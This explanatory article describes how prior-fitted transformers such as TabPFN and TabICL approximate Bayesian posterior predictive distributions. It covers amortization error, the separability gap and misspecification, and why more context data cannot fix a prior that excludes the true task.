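# How prior-fitted transformers behave on tasks outside their pretraining distribution

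## What is a prior-fitted transformer, and what is it trained to do?

A prior-fitted transformer is a neural network that can make predictions for a new dataset without further training. Its developers train it once on millions of small artificial prediction problems. A user then gives it some rows of a real table with their answers, plus a row whose answer is missing, and the network predicts the missing answer in a single pass of computation. It has the same basic architecture as a large language model and also relies on in-context learning, which means the examples in the input shape the prediction while the network's weights stay fixed.

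*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method under the name prior-data fitted network, or PFN. The "prior" is the distribution that generates the artificial problems. Much of the method's appeal comes from a mathematical result showing that a perfectly trained network makes the same predictions as Bayesian inference with that prior. The result only covers data that the prior can generate, so it doesn't establish how the network behaves on real data, which come from elsewhere.

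### An example: lines with random slopes

Suppose every problem is a straight line through the origin, y = wx, plus some noise. A *task* is then one value of the slope w. The *prior* is the distribution of slopes, say a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The inputs x are uniform between 0 and 4, and the noise is normal with variance 0.25. The *context* is the set of example pairs, for instance (1, 0.85) and (2, 2.2). The *query* is a new input, say x = 3, whose y the model has to predict.

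Bayes' rule weights each slope by its prior probability times the probability that it would have produced the context. In this example, the result is a normal distribution over slopes with mean 1.00 and variance 1/21. An ordinary least-squares fit gives 1.05; the prior pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. The Bayesian prediction averages over all slopes with these weights, rather than using only the best one. This gives a normal distribution for y with mean 3 and variance of about 0.68, of which 0.43 comes from uncertainty about the slope and 0.25 from the noise.

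This averaged prediction is the *posterior predictive distribution*, or PPD. Writing t for the task and D for the context, the general formula is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

and with a finite list of tasks the integral becomes a weighted sum. The average need not resemble any single task. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained a PFN only on step functions, and its predictions came out smooth, because the exact PPD averages over steps at many positions. So a prediction that looks like nothing in the prior can still be the correct Bayesian one.

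The integral has a closed form for straight lines but not for most interesting priors. The standard approximations, Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational inference, start over on each dataset and typically need formulas for the probability of a task and of the data given the task. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a PFN needs only a program that can generate datasets. This much weaker requirement lets developers use priors that the older methods couldn't handle.

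### The training procedure

One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a task from the prior (in the example, a slope).
2. Draw a dataset from that task.
3. Hide the label of one of the data points, which becomes the query. The rest are the context.
4. Feed the context and the query input to the network, which outputs a probability distribution for the hidden label.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss, i.e. minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

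The next step uses a new task and dataset. The network never receives the slope, and nobody computes a PPD. In practice, Müller and colleagues hide several labels at once and vary the size of the context. Their network has no information about the order of the examples, and each query can draw on the context but not on the other queries. For numerical targets, it outputs a probability for each interval of y, with the boundaries chosen so that every interval is equally probable under the prior.

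Why should guessing hidden labels produce Bayesian predictions? Write q(y | x, D) for the network's output. Training minimizes the average loss

L = E[ −log q(y | x, D) ]

over tasks, datasets and queries from the prior. Now consider only those cases that share a particular context D and query x. Many different tasks could have produced them, and across those tasks the hidden label follows exactly the PPD, p(y | x, D). So we can take the average in two stages, first over y given x and D, then over x and D. Adding and subtracting log p(y | x, D) inside the first stage gives

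L = E[ KL( p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D) ) ] + E[ H( p(· | x, D) ) ]

where both averages now run over x and D. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p − log q when y follows p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. H is the entropy of the PPD, the uncertainty that remains even for an exact Bayesian. It doesn't depend on the network, so for the purposes of training it is a constant. Minimizing the loss therefore means minimizing the expected divergence from the PPD, and the lowest possible value belongs to a network that outputs the PPD itself.

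### Where the loss determines the answer

The expectation in that formula is over contexts and queries drawn from the prior. Müller and colleagues therefore state their result only for x and D that have positive density under the prior, and they assume that some setting of the weights can represent the PPD. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) express the same condition in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* by saying that the minimizer is unique "almost surely" under the training distribution. This means that two predictors that both reach the minimum can differ only on a set of cases with total probability zero.

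This matters little for data from the prior, but outside the prior the training loss does not constrain the network's predictions. In the example, all inputs lie between 0 and 4. Two networks could make identical predictions on that range, while at x = 10 one continues the line and the other returns zero. Their losses would be identical, and more training data from the same prior would not favor either one. The behavior at x = 10 therefore depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the path the optimizer took.

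Real networks also don't reach the minimum. Hülskamp and colleagues call the remaining expected divergence the *amortization error* and attribute it to three sources: the limited set of functions the network can represent, the finite number of pretraining datasets, and imperfect optimization. This error can be very small on tractable priors, but because it is an average, the network can still be badly wrong on contexts that the prior very rarely generates.

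### TabPFN and TabICL

The best-known PFNs work on tables. In *TabPFN*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on about 9 million synthetic classification datasets. Training took 20 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. The model handled up to 1,000 training rows, 100 numerical features and 10 classes.

Half of its training datasets came from randomly generated neural networks, and half from *structural causal models*. A structural causal model is a graph of variables whose arrows run from causes to effects without loops, and each variable is a function of its direct causes plus noise. To make a dataset, the program draws a random graph and random functions, picks some variables as features and one as the target, and runs fresh noise through the graph once for each row. The features may be causes or effects of the target. The prior gives higher probability to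 graphs with few nodes and parameters, a deliberate use of Occam's razor.

Prior Labs released the current version, TabPFN-3.5, in September 2026. The company's *Changelog* (2026) lists new features for November but no newer model. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the model has 220 million parameters, accepts up to a million rows, and uses one set of weights for classification and regression. Its prior closely follows the one in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), which still uses structural causal models but has a much wider range of graphs and functions and adds spatial and temporal structure.

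TabICL, from a team at the French research institute Inria, is the main fully open counterpart. The original *TabICL* (2025) drew 70% of its synthetic datasets from ordinary structural causal models and 30% from a variant in which decision trees link the variables. TabICL's documentation now lists TabICLv2, from February 2026, as the default. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes a new prior with eight types of random function and pretraining on about 35 million datasets. For regression, the network predicts 999 quantiles of the target, using a loss suited to quantiles instead of cross-entropy. The ideal solution is still the PPD, described by its quantiles.

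TabICLv2's data generator discards any dataset on which a simple tree-based model can't reliably beat a constant guess. In the first stage of pretraining, this filter removed roughly 35% of classification datasets and 25% of regression datasets. It speeds up training, but it also leaves the effective prior with few tables whose features are useless for predicting the target, and such tables exist in practice.

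### The small regression models of the laboratory

Nobody can compute the exact PPD for priors as rich as these, so it is hard to tell whether TabPFN's or TabICL's predictions on a given table are Bayesian. Researchers who want to check therefore train small transformers on priors simple enough that they can derive the exact PPD by hand.

The usual setup comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). Each task is a linear function of 20 inputs, with weights drawn from a normal distribution and no noise in the outputs. The model, a 9.5-million-parameter transformer similar to GPT-2, reads input-output pairs in sequence and predicts each output from its input and the pairs before it. Training covers 32 million different weight vectors.

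Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used 8 inputs, up to 16 examples and noise of variance 0.25. More importantly, they changed the prior by drawing a finite list of weight vectors at the start and training only on tasks from that list. The experimenter can control the length of the list, and practically every new linear function is an *out-of-prior task*.

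Both groups trained with squared error, and their models output a single number rather than a distribution. For a prediction a, the expected squared error given the context is the variance of y plus the squared distance between a and the mean of the PPD. The variance does not depend on a, so the best prediction is the PPD's mean. The same limit on uniqueness applies here.

These models differ from TabPFN in size, loss and how they handle order, and their priors are much simpler. They are useful because their predictions can be compared with an exact Bayesian answer. Each finding about them needs separate evidence that it transfers to the large tabular models.

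### Three ways of leaving the prior

"Outside the prior" covers several situations, and Bayesian theory has different things to say about them.

**The task is outside the support, but its data could have come from the prior.** Suppose the true rule is the curve y = x², and the context is (1, 1) and (2, 4). The prior contains only lines through the origin, so it excludes this curve. But it also includes noise of unlimited size, which can turn any line into any set of points, so Bayes' rule still applies. It gives an average slope of 1.71 and a prediction of 5.1 at x = 3, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The PPD is well defined, but its mean is more than four standard deviations below the true value of 9. A network that returns 5.1 is doing what it was trained to do. Statisticians call this *misspecification*.

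**The prior gives the data no probability.** In this case, the training prior provides no Bayesian answer to compare the network's prediction with. Without noise, for example, no line in the prior passes through both points, so every slope has weight zero, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, and there is no PPD. Müller and colleagues (2024) write that the posterior is "simply not defined" for such inputs. Garg and colleagues created such a case by giving noisy outputs to a model trained on noiseless ones. With more than 20 examples, no linear function of 20 inputs fits the noisy data exactly. A dataset can also be impossible because of its shape. TabICLv2 was pretrained on contexts of 300 to 60,000 rows, so strictly speaking its prior gives a table of 100 rows no probability, even if the contents are ordinary.

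**The query comes from a different distribution than the context.** The context may be typical, with inputs between 0 and 4, while the query is at x = 10. The formula for the line still yields an answer, since the context determines a distribution over slopes and a line of any slope can be extended to 10. With the original context, that answer has mean 10 and a standard deviation of 2.2. But no query at 10 ever occurs in training, so the loss never penalizes the network for giving a different answer there. Garg and colleagues tested a version of this, with context inputs in one region of the space and the query in another. Developers can also add such shifts to the prior. Prior Labs expanded TabPFN-3's prior with tasks that require extrapolation, and TabPFN-3.5's with datasets in which the test rows belong to a different group than the training rows. Some query shifts that were outside an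 older TabPFN's prior are therefore inside the current one's.

Improbable and impossible data are sharply distinct in theory, but much less so for a trained network. Müller and colleagues point out that data with near-zero likelihood and data with zero likelihood are equivalent in practice, because neither typically appears in training. A few points from the curve are enough to make a context this improbable. With noise, and inputs fixed at 1 and 2, about one context in 23 from the prior is as improbable as the two points above. Adding the curve's points at 3 and 4 lowers the figure to about one in five quintillion. The PPD exists in both cases, but no training run will contain anything like the longer context.

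Hülskamp and colleagues formalize part of this by splitting the tasks a deployed model meets into a share the prior can express and a share it can't. They write that the second share has no PPD to compare the network with, which seems too strong. This is true when the data are impossible under the prior, but four noisy points from a curve do have a PPD under a prior of lines. In both cases, pretraining puts little or no constraint on the network. For a real table and a prior as complicated as TabPFN's, it is often unclear which of these situations applies.

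## How closely does it match the Bayesian answer on tasks from its prior?

On data from its own prior, a trained PFN usually comes very close to the exact PPD. The remaining error is small on average, but most of it comes from a small share of predictions, and it grows on data that pretraining rarely covered. For some simple priors, the usual architecture can't compute the PPD, however long it trains.

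### The first comparisons

The cleanest test uses a prior with a known PPD. In 2021, Müller and colleagues used Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions where the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The PPD is then also normal, and a formula gives its mean and variance. The network's mean and confidence band were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The match stayed close on datasets of up to 2,000 examples and improved with more pretraining data.

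For priors where the exact PPD has no formula, the PFN was compared with standard approximations. One such prior was a small Bayesian neural network, where the labeling rule is a neural network with random weights. The PFN matched the loss of variational inference about 1,000 times faster, and that of NUTS, a widely used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, about 10,000 times faster. These results are good evidence that the PFN is fast, but weak evidence that it is accurate, because comparing it with a method that does worse can't show how far it is from the exact PPD, which no predictor can beat on average under the prior. Hülskamp and colleagues raise this problem, and add that the early tests used simple priors and small contexts.

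In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) used tasks whose posterior is easy to write down. In one experiment, each task is a random permutation of 20 symbols, and the context reveals some of the input-output pairs. For a new symbol, the exact prediction is uniform over the outputs not yet taken. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ permutations and training used 100,000 samples, so memorizing those samples would not help. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters had an average KL divergence from the exact answer of only 0.0008 nats.

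The second task was to track a hidden state that changes at random. The paper reports an average divergence of 0.0001 nats and an average total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) of 0.018. These figures are inconsistent, since a total variation that large implies a divergence of at least 0.0006 nats, though a divergence of 0.0006 would still be a close match.

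### A comparison with a stronger reference

None of these priors closely resembles TabICL's, and there is no practical way to compute a reference answer for TabICL's. MCMC has to evaluate how probable the data are under a given causal graph, which requires averaging over hidden variables. That probability can jump or drop to zero when the generator turns numbers into categories, and the number of parameters changes with the graph.

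In October 2026, Hülskamp and colleagues got around this by replacing only part of the prior. They kept TabICL's feature generator but replaced its labels with binary labels from a random neural network with four inputs and two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units. They also ran a simpler version with normally distributed features. They pretrained TabICLv2-type models from scratch on these priors, using 50,000 batches of 64 tables, and tested them on 512 new tasks per network width, with contexts of 4 to 4,096 rows.

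For every test task, the reference prediction pooled 24 MCMC chains. Each chain ran 50,000 warm-up steps and then 10,000 sampling steps, and every tenth sampling step was kept. The pooled prediction stopped improving after about 12 chains.

This time the reference had a slightly lower average loss than the PFN, as expected. Models deviated more from the reference at small contexts if they had been pretrained on all table sizes equally often, and at large contexts if they had been pretrained mostly on small tables.

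A PFN can have a small gap in average loss and still make detectable errors. At 4,096 rows, the PFN's divergence from the pooled reference was 5.5 times that of a single chain, or 11 times for the model pretrained mostly on small tables. For more than a third of inputs, its prediction lay outside the range of all 24 chains. The PFN was also underconfident where the reference was confident. An ordinary calibration check would not have detected these errors, because calibration averages over many inputs. From 64 rows upwards, the calibration slope was within 0.03 of the ideal value.

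Most of the error came from a small share of inputs, spread over many tasks. With 1,024 rows or more, the worst tenth of inputs accounted for over 80% of the total divergence, while the worst tenth of tasks accounted for at most a third. The inputs with the largest divergence lay near the decision boundary, where the more probable class changes.

Hülskamp and colleagues conclude that the deviations are confined to inputs that are rare under the prior. For individual inputs this is partly an inference, because they measured closeness to the boundary rather than rarity, and the MCMC chains also disagree most near the boundary. The effect of table size is more direct evidence, as is a test that stretched the normal features by a factor of 1.5, 2 or 3 and left the labeling rule unchanged. The stretched tables were improbable but still possible under the prior, and the prior draws the rule independently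 of the features, so the exact PPD was still the right target. The gap between the PFN and the exact PPD grew with the stretch at every context size from 64 rows up.

In a smaller experiment, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained a PFN on step functions, then gave it data that fit this prior less and less well. The exact PPD existed throughout, but the network's predictions gradually moved away from it and ended up close to the value of the nearest example.

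For numerical targets, Hülskamp and colleagues found that the gap at intermediate context sizes came almost entirely from low-noise tasks. On these tasks the exact posterior narrows quickly, and the PFN's predictions were wider and less accurate. At the largest context sizes the PFN did better than the reference on these tasks, so some of its apparent improvement with context size comes from the reference getting worse.

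### Three sources of amortization error

Write R(q) for a predictor's average loss under the prior. The amortization error of a trained network q̂ is R(q̂) − R(PPD). To split it up, Hülskamp and colleagues introduce two ideal networks with the same architecture. One, q_M, has the lowest possible loss on the M datasets that pretraining happened to use. The other, q*, has the lowest possible average loss under the whole prior. Then

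R(q̂) − R(PPD) = [R(q̂) − R(q_M)] + [R(q_M) − R(q*)] + [R(q*) − R(PPD)]

where the brackets correspond to the three sources named in the previous section. In order, they are the *optimization error*, the *estimation error* (from the finite number of pretraining datasets) and the *approximation error* (from the limits of the architecture).

More pretraining data reliably reduces only the estimation error. Theory predicts that this error falls in proportion to 1/M, and in small models it fell as 1/M raised to a measured power between 0.86 and 1.14. A larger network can reduce the approximation error. The optimization error isn't guaranteed to shrink with more data or a larger network, and nobody can measure it separately because q_M and q* are unknown. It probably isn't zero, because separately trained networks still disagree on some predictions when the estimation error is very small.

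*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives a bound with a similar structure for a network pretrained on N sequences of p examples each, where m is a parameter for the size of the architecture. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected gap to the Bayesian predictor is at most the smallest gap the architecture allows, plus m/(pN) + 1/N. A larger m reduces the smallest achievable gap but requires more data to keep m/(pN) small. The bound applies to the network with the lowest training loss, so it excludes optimization error.

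### The query is also evidence about the task

Measuring any of these errors requires the right reference prediction. The PPD formula in the previous section weights each task by p(t | D), its probability given the context. This is correct for the random lines, where the inputs carry no information about the slope. In general, though, pretraining rewards the best prediction of y given both D and x. When the query's features x are evidence about the task, the reference should weight each task by p(t | D, x) instead.

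Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, therefore distinguish two predictions:

query-updated: π(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | x, D) dt

context-updated: π̄(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

Training targets the query-updated one, although the literature had generally assumed the other. They are equal if the prior is *separable*, i.e. if it draws the distribution of the features independently of the labeling rule. In general, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each task by p(x | t), the probability that the task would produce this query, and the difference is

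π(y | x, D) − π̄(y | x, D) = Cov( p(y | x, t), p(x | t) ) / E[ p(x | t) ]

where the covariance and the mean are over tasks, weighted by p(t | D). A label becomes more probable if the tasks that favor it are also the ones likely to produce such a query.

The test used a prior small enough to enumerate. Each task has two cluster centers a < b, drawn from the whole numbers between −4 and 4. Each row is equally likely to be class 0 or class 1, and its single feature is normally distributed around a for class 0 or b for class 1, with standard deviation 0.5. Suppose the context has two rows, both class 0 at x = 0, and the query is at x = 1. Given the context, a is probably 0, but b is still uncertain. The context-updated prediction gives class 1 a probability of 0.35. The query-updated prediction gives it 0.66, because a row at x = 1 would be unlikely if b were 3 or 4, which makes b = 1 more probable.

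Kobialka and colleagues trained one set of small TabICL models in the usual way. For a second set, they labeled each query using a fresh task drawn from p(t | D), which makes the context-updated prediction the correct target. Each set closely followed its own target. Judging the first set against the context-updated prediction would have made it seem about 95 times less accurate than it was.

Priors built from causal graphs are usually not separable. Let A be a standard normal variable and B = bA + noise, with noise variance 1. If B is the target, the feature A has variance 1, and knowing it leaves the target with variance 1. If A is the target, the feature B has variance 1 + b², and knowing it leaves the target with variance 1/(1 + b²). So a high-variance feature suggests that the target is easy to predict. Standardizing the features removes this clue, but mixing generators that differ in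 both their features and their labeling rules creates others. The priors of TabPFN and TabICL both mix generators.

The MCMC comparison avoids the problem because its labeling rule is independent of the features. A comparison on a non-separable prior would need to weight each MCMC draw by an additional factor of p(x | t). For typical queries, the two predictions converge as the context grows and the posterior concentrates on one task, although under misspecification both can converge to a poor labeling rule. How much the distinction matters for production models is still unknown.

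### Failures inside the prior

The amortization error can also be large for a very simple prior. Müller and colleagues (2024) trained a PFN on coin flips. Each task is a coin whose probability of heads is one of 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99, and the examples have no features, only outcomes. For contexts that contain only heads, the exact probability that the next flip is heads rises from 0.66 after one head to 0.91 after ten, but the network's estimate did not change with the number of heads.

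This happens because an attention layer computes a weighted average of the examples, and the softmax function forces the weights to sum to 1. The average of ten identical vectors is the same as the average of one. The architecture also has no positional information to distinguish the examples, so information about how many flips came up heads is lost. By the same reasoning, the model should struggle to distinguish 3 heads in 4 flips from 30 in 40, although the second context justifies much more confidence.

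Earlier work had found this limitation in other settings. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), a standard transformer scored between 25% and 32% at counting the cells of each color in a grid, while a variant without the constraint on the weights scored 100%.

This is approximation error, so more training can't fix it. It probably matters less for tables with continuous features, where exact duplicates are rare. The close match to MCMC across widely varying context sizes supports this.

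Other failures are harder to diagnose. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) reports transformers that inferred which class of rule had produced the data with an average error below 0.001 in the class probabilities. But a model that had to invert a permutation given at the start of the input and then do modular arithmetic with the result reached only 18.6% accuracy, against 6.25% for guessing. A model trained on the inversion alone reached 100%, so the difficulty lies in combining the steps. The accuracy figures don't show whether training failed to find suitable weights or no such weights exist.

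### What theory guarantees

For Gaussian processes, suitable weights do exist. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, construct them explicitly. Computing the exact mean and variance amounts to solving linear equations with one unknown per context row. In the construction, each attention layer performs one step of an iterative solver, and a small network at the end converts the mean and variance into probabilities for C intervals of y. With L layers, the total variation distance from the exact PPD is at most a constant times

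e^(−(1−ρ)L) + δ + 1/C + ε

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how hard the equations are to solve, δ is the error of the final network, and ε is the probability that y falls outside the range the intervals cover. In experiments with trainable versions of this architecture, the error did fall with more layers and more intervals.

The construction also shows why normalized attention is useful despite the coin problem. Without normalization, a solver tuned to one range of context sizes can become unstable on larger ones. Unnormalized models pretrained on 64 to 128 rows had sharply higher errors outside that range, while normalized models stayed stable. Kang and colleagues keep the count by using the sum of the unnormalized weights to scale another part of each layer, which an ordinary transformer layer doesn't do.

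For a common type of Gaussian process, Kang and colleagues' guarantee for large contexts uses a number of layers that grows in proportion to the number of rows to reach a fixed accuracy. It would need thousands of layers for thousands of rows, while recent TabPFN models have 18 to 24. Trained PFNs presumably use more efficient methods or make some error, and Kang and colleagues caution that the scaling need not apply to practical models. They also stress that proving that good weights exist does not show that pretraining finds them.

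*Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much pretraining is enough for transformers that output the posterior mean and covariance of a quantity such as an average treatment effect. Let K be the complexity of the prior, roughly the number of coefficients needed to describe the data distributions it generates. Up to logarithmic factors, a number of parameters and of pretraining datasets proportional to K² can suffice for accurate results on nearly all data distributions drawn from the prior, or from one sufficiently close to it. But guaranteeing accuracy on one particular distribution chosen in advance, even one inside the prior, for every network with near-minimal training loss requires a number of pretraining datasets exponential in K.

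## Can more data make up for a prior that leaves out the true task?

More data generally can't make up for a prior that leaves out the true task if the predictor is exactly Bayesian. As the context grows, its predictions converge to those of the task in the prior that is closest to the truth, and more data does not remove the remaining error. The predictor can do worse after a thousand examples than after none. A trained transformer does not necessarily follow the exact posterior that far, but its architecture separately limits the benefit of more data. More data helps more reliably when the predictor relies on examples near the query, or when the goal is to estimate an average instead of individual labels.

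### With few examples, averaging can help

The posterior predictive distribution (PPD) can take shapes that no single task in the prior has. For example, Müller and colleagues (2024) got smooth predictions from a prior of step functions.

Another of their priors contained only sine curves of one amplitude and one frequency, shifted sideways by different amounts. Given data from a sine of another frequency, the network predicted a flat line, matching the exact PPD. No shift fit the data much better than the others, and a sine averaged over all shifts is zero. The flat line is a sensible prediction because its mean squared error is half that of an unrelated sine of the same amplitude.

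Both predictions depend on many tasks fitting the data about equally well. If one task fits even slightly better, it will dominate the posterior as the context grows.

### Why the posterior settles on one task

Take two tasks, s and t, that differ only in how they label inputs. Each example multiplies the odds of s against t by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to its label. After n examples,

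log [ p(s | D) / p(t | D) ] = log [ p(s) / p(t) ] + Σ log [ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, s) / p(yᵢ | xᵢ, t) ]

For large n, the sum is close to n times its average value, which is KL(truth ‖ t) − KL(truth ‖ s), so the odds grow exponentially in favor of the task with the smaller KL divergence from the truth. If the list of tasks is finite and has a unique closest member, this argument is nearly a complete proof that the posterior concentrates on that member. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore measure misspecification by the divergence between the truth and the nearest supported task.

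With infinitely many tasks, the conclusion needs extra conditions. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) analyzes when the posterior gathers near the tasks with the smallest divergence. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by example that prior weight close to the nearest task isn't enough.

The posterior can also stay spread out over several poor models. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) shows that the most harmful form of misspecification it studies can occur only when this happens. It also shows that, under some conditions, a Bayesian who trusts the prior expects the posterior to concentrate quickly, so a posterior that is still spread out on a large dataset is a warning sign. A PFN outputs only the prediction averaged over the posterior, so this sign is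 hard to see.

### A coin that the prior excludes

Müller and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin. The prior contains two equally likely tasks, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3 and one that lands heads with probability 0.6. The real coin is fair.

Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.6 coin over the 0.3 coin by 0.6/0.3, which adds 0.693 to the log-odds. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, which subtracts 0.560. If the true coin is fair, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.067 nats per flip. This equals the difference between the two coins' divergences from the fair coin, which are 0.087 for the 0.3 coin and 0.020 for the 0.6 coin. If exactly half of the flips are heads, the predictions change as follows.

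| Flips | Posterior probability of the 0.6 coin | Predicted probability of heads | Excess loss per flip (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.661 | 0.498 | below 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.966 | 0.590 | 0.0164 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.600 | 0.0202 |

The prediction starts at 0.45, passes the correct value of 0.5 just after ten flips and settles at 0.6. Averaged over all random sequences, it crosses 0.5 later, after a little over 20 flips, because a chance run of tails can favor the 0.3 coin for a while. The last column shows how much the expected loss on the next flip exceeds that of a predictor that knows the coin is fair. In the long run, this excess is about four times what it was before the first flip.

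The same two tasks can give a better prediction. Weighting the 0.3 coin by 1/3 and the 0.6 coin by 2/3 gives an average of exactly 0.5. The posterior passes through these weights but does not stay there, because Bayes' rule weights each task by the probability that it alone produced all the data, not by how much it improves the mixture's prediction. In the long run, the posterior matches the best-predicting mixture only if the prior contains the true task.

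*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes an alternative posterior that, unlike the ordinary one, converges to the mixture with the best predictions. It concentrates on the true task as usual if the model is correct, but stays spread out if the model is wrong. A PFN trained in the standard way targets the ordinary posterior, so its developers would need a different training objective to get this behavior.

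*Better together?* (2017) has an even simpler case in which data make predictions worse. The model assumes normal data with variance 1 and an unknown mean, with a standard normal prior on the mean. Before any data, its prediction is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. If the true mean is 0, the variance of the prediction converges to 1 as data accumulate. The initial prediction has lower expected log loss than this limit whenever the true variance exceeds about 1.39. The paper suggests detecting this problem by predicting each example from the ones before it and tracking the score. PFNs suit this check because each prediction takes only a forward pass.

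### The same problem with curves

A mixture of functions can match the true function exactly even when each function in it fits badly. Müller and colleagues extended their step-function prior to include downward steps, then supplied data from a curve that goes up and comes back down.

Suppose the true curve is 0.5 in the middle third of the input range and 0 elsewhere. It is exactly the equal-weight average of two steps, one rising from −0.5 to 0.5 at the first boundary and the other falling from 0.5 to −0.5 at the second. But each of these steps misses the curve by 0.5 in both outer thirds, while a single shallow step from 0 to 0.25 never misses by more than 0.25. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, a typical example multiplies the odds in favor of the shallow step by about 500. The two steps that average to the curve therefore get almost no weight, and the prediction is much too flat.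 The exact PPD in Müller and colleagues' experiment had this flaw, and more data would not have fixed it.

More data can reduce the reported uncertainty without removing the error. This happens with the random lines from the first section when the true rule is y = x². If inputs are uniform between 0 and 4, the closest line has a slope of E[x³]/E[x²] = 3. As the context grows, the uncertainty about the slope disappears, and the PPD at x = 1 approaches a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, all of it from noise. The true value is 1, four standard deviations away. At x = 4, the line gives 12 instead of 16, an error of eight standard deviations.

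The closest task also depends on where the inputs lie. If they were uniform between 0 and 2, the closest slope would be 1.5.

Even with a very flexible prior, a model can become overconfident. Müller and colleagues took a Gaussian process whose prior contained only smooth functions and fitted it to between 10 and 400 evenly spaced points from a step function. With few points, the 95% confidence band mostly included the step, but as points were added, the band narrowed around a curve that was too smooth.

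Müller and colleagues treat learning a step function with a prior over smooth functions as another case of convergence to a wrong task, but it differs from the coin example. Smooth functions can approximate a step as closely as desired except in a shrinking region around the jump, so no smooth function is the closest one. Theory suggests that the average error over all inputs keeps shrinking with more data, but predictions near the jump remain overconfident.

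### When the prior links features and labels

So far, tasks have competed only on how well they explain the labels. But as the previous section explained, the priors of TabPFN and TabICL also link the features to the labeling rule. For such priors, the posterior settles on the task that best explains whole rows. Its divergence from the truth has two parts:

KL(truth ‖ task) = KL for the features + average KL for the labels given the features

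The posterior can concentrate on a task that fits the features well even if it predicts the labels badly. Kobialka and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in label accuracy, which they call the *optimality gap*, can be arbitrarily large.

Their proof uses a prior with two tasks. The true feature X and label Y are independent standard normal variables. Task A has the correct label distribution but centers the features on 4.24, while Task B has the correct feature distribution but centers the labels on 4. These numbers are one instance of their general formula. Task A diverges from the truth by 9 nats per row, all from the features, and Task B by 8, all from the labels. The log odds of B over A grow by about one nat per row, so after 20 rows the odds are about 500 million to one. The prediction settles on 4, although the true mean is 0 and Task A would have predicted it correctly. Moving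 both centers further out can make the error arbitrarily large.

Using the query's features as evidence doesn't change this limit. A separable prior would help, because its support would also include the combination of correct features and correct labels. More generally, under a separable prior, the posterior's limit predicts labels as well as any task in the prior's support.

Separable priors also have a disadvantage, because a link between features and labels can be useful when real data have the same link. Kobialka and colleagues pretrained a TabICL variant that also takes in unlabeled rows. On real classification datasets with 16 to 96 labeled rows, adding the unlabeled rows raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. Finding out whether current production models gain or lose from the link overall would require retraining one at full scale on a separable version of its prior.

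### What a fixed network does with a large context

The results so far concern the exact PPD, which a PFN only approximates. Outside the prior, the two can differ. In one of Müller and colleagues' tests, the exact prediction got worse as the context grew, while the network kept predicting the true kind of curve, a sine with a slope. The context stayed within the sizes used in pretraining, so this was an approximation error that happened to improve the prediction. In *Position*, Müller and colleagues describe it as an open question when PFNs can learn from additional data outside their prior.

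Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, studied this question without assuming that the network is Bayesian. He wanted to explain why the original TabPFN, pretrained on datasets of at most about 1,000 rows, kept improving when users gave it more. Bayesian theory can't explain this, because the network isn't guaranteed to behave like a posterior predictive distribution at dataset sizes that weren't in its training.

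Nagler instead treats the network as an ordinary statistical method whose settings happen to have been tuned on simulated data. Write q for the predicted probability of a label, p₀ for the true one, and E[q] for the average prediction over all contexts of size n from the true task. Then

q − p₀ = (q − E[q]) + (E[q] − p₀)

The first term, which Nagler calls *variance*, is the error due to the particular examples in the context. The second, the *bias*, is the error that remains after averaging over contexts.

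The variance goes to zero as the number of examples n grows, provided each example has little enough effect on the prediction. If replacing one example changes the prediction by at most a constant times 1/n^α, then the variance term is at most of order n^(1/2−α) with high probability, which goes to zero if α is greater than 1/2. Nagler proves that a one-layer transformer with bounded inputs and weights achieves α = 1, because attention weights sum to 1 and the bounds keep any example's weight from being much larger than 1/n. This holds for any parameters within the bounds, so the variance falls even if the network learned nothing useful in pretraining.

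Bias is harder to remove. For it to vanish across a rich set of tasks, the predictor must become *local*, meaning that examples far from the query stop affecting the prediction as the number of examples grows. Otherwise, changing the labels far away would change the prediction at the query, even though the true answer there stayed the same. Locality alone is not sufficient, since a constant prediction is also local.

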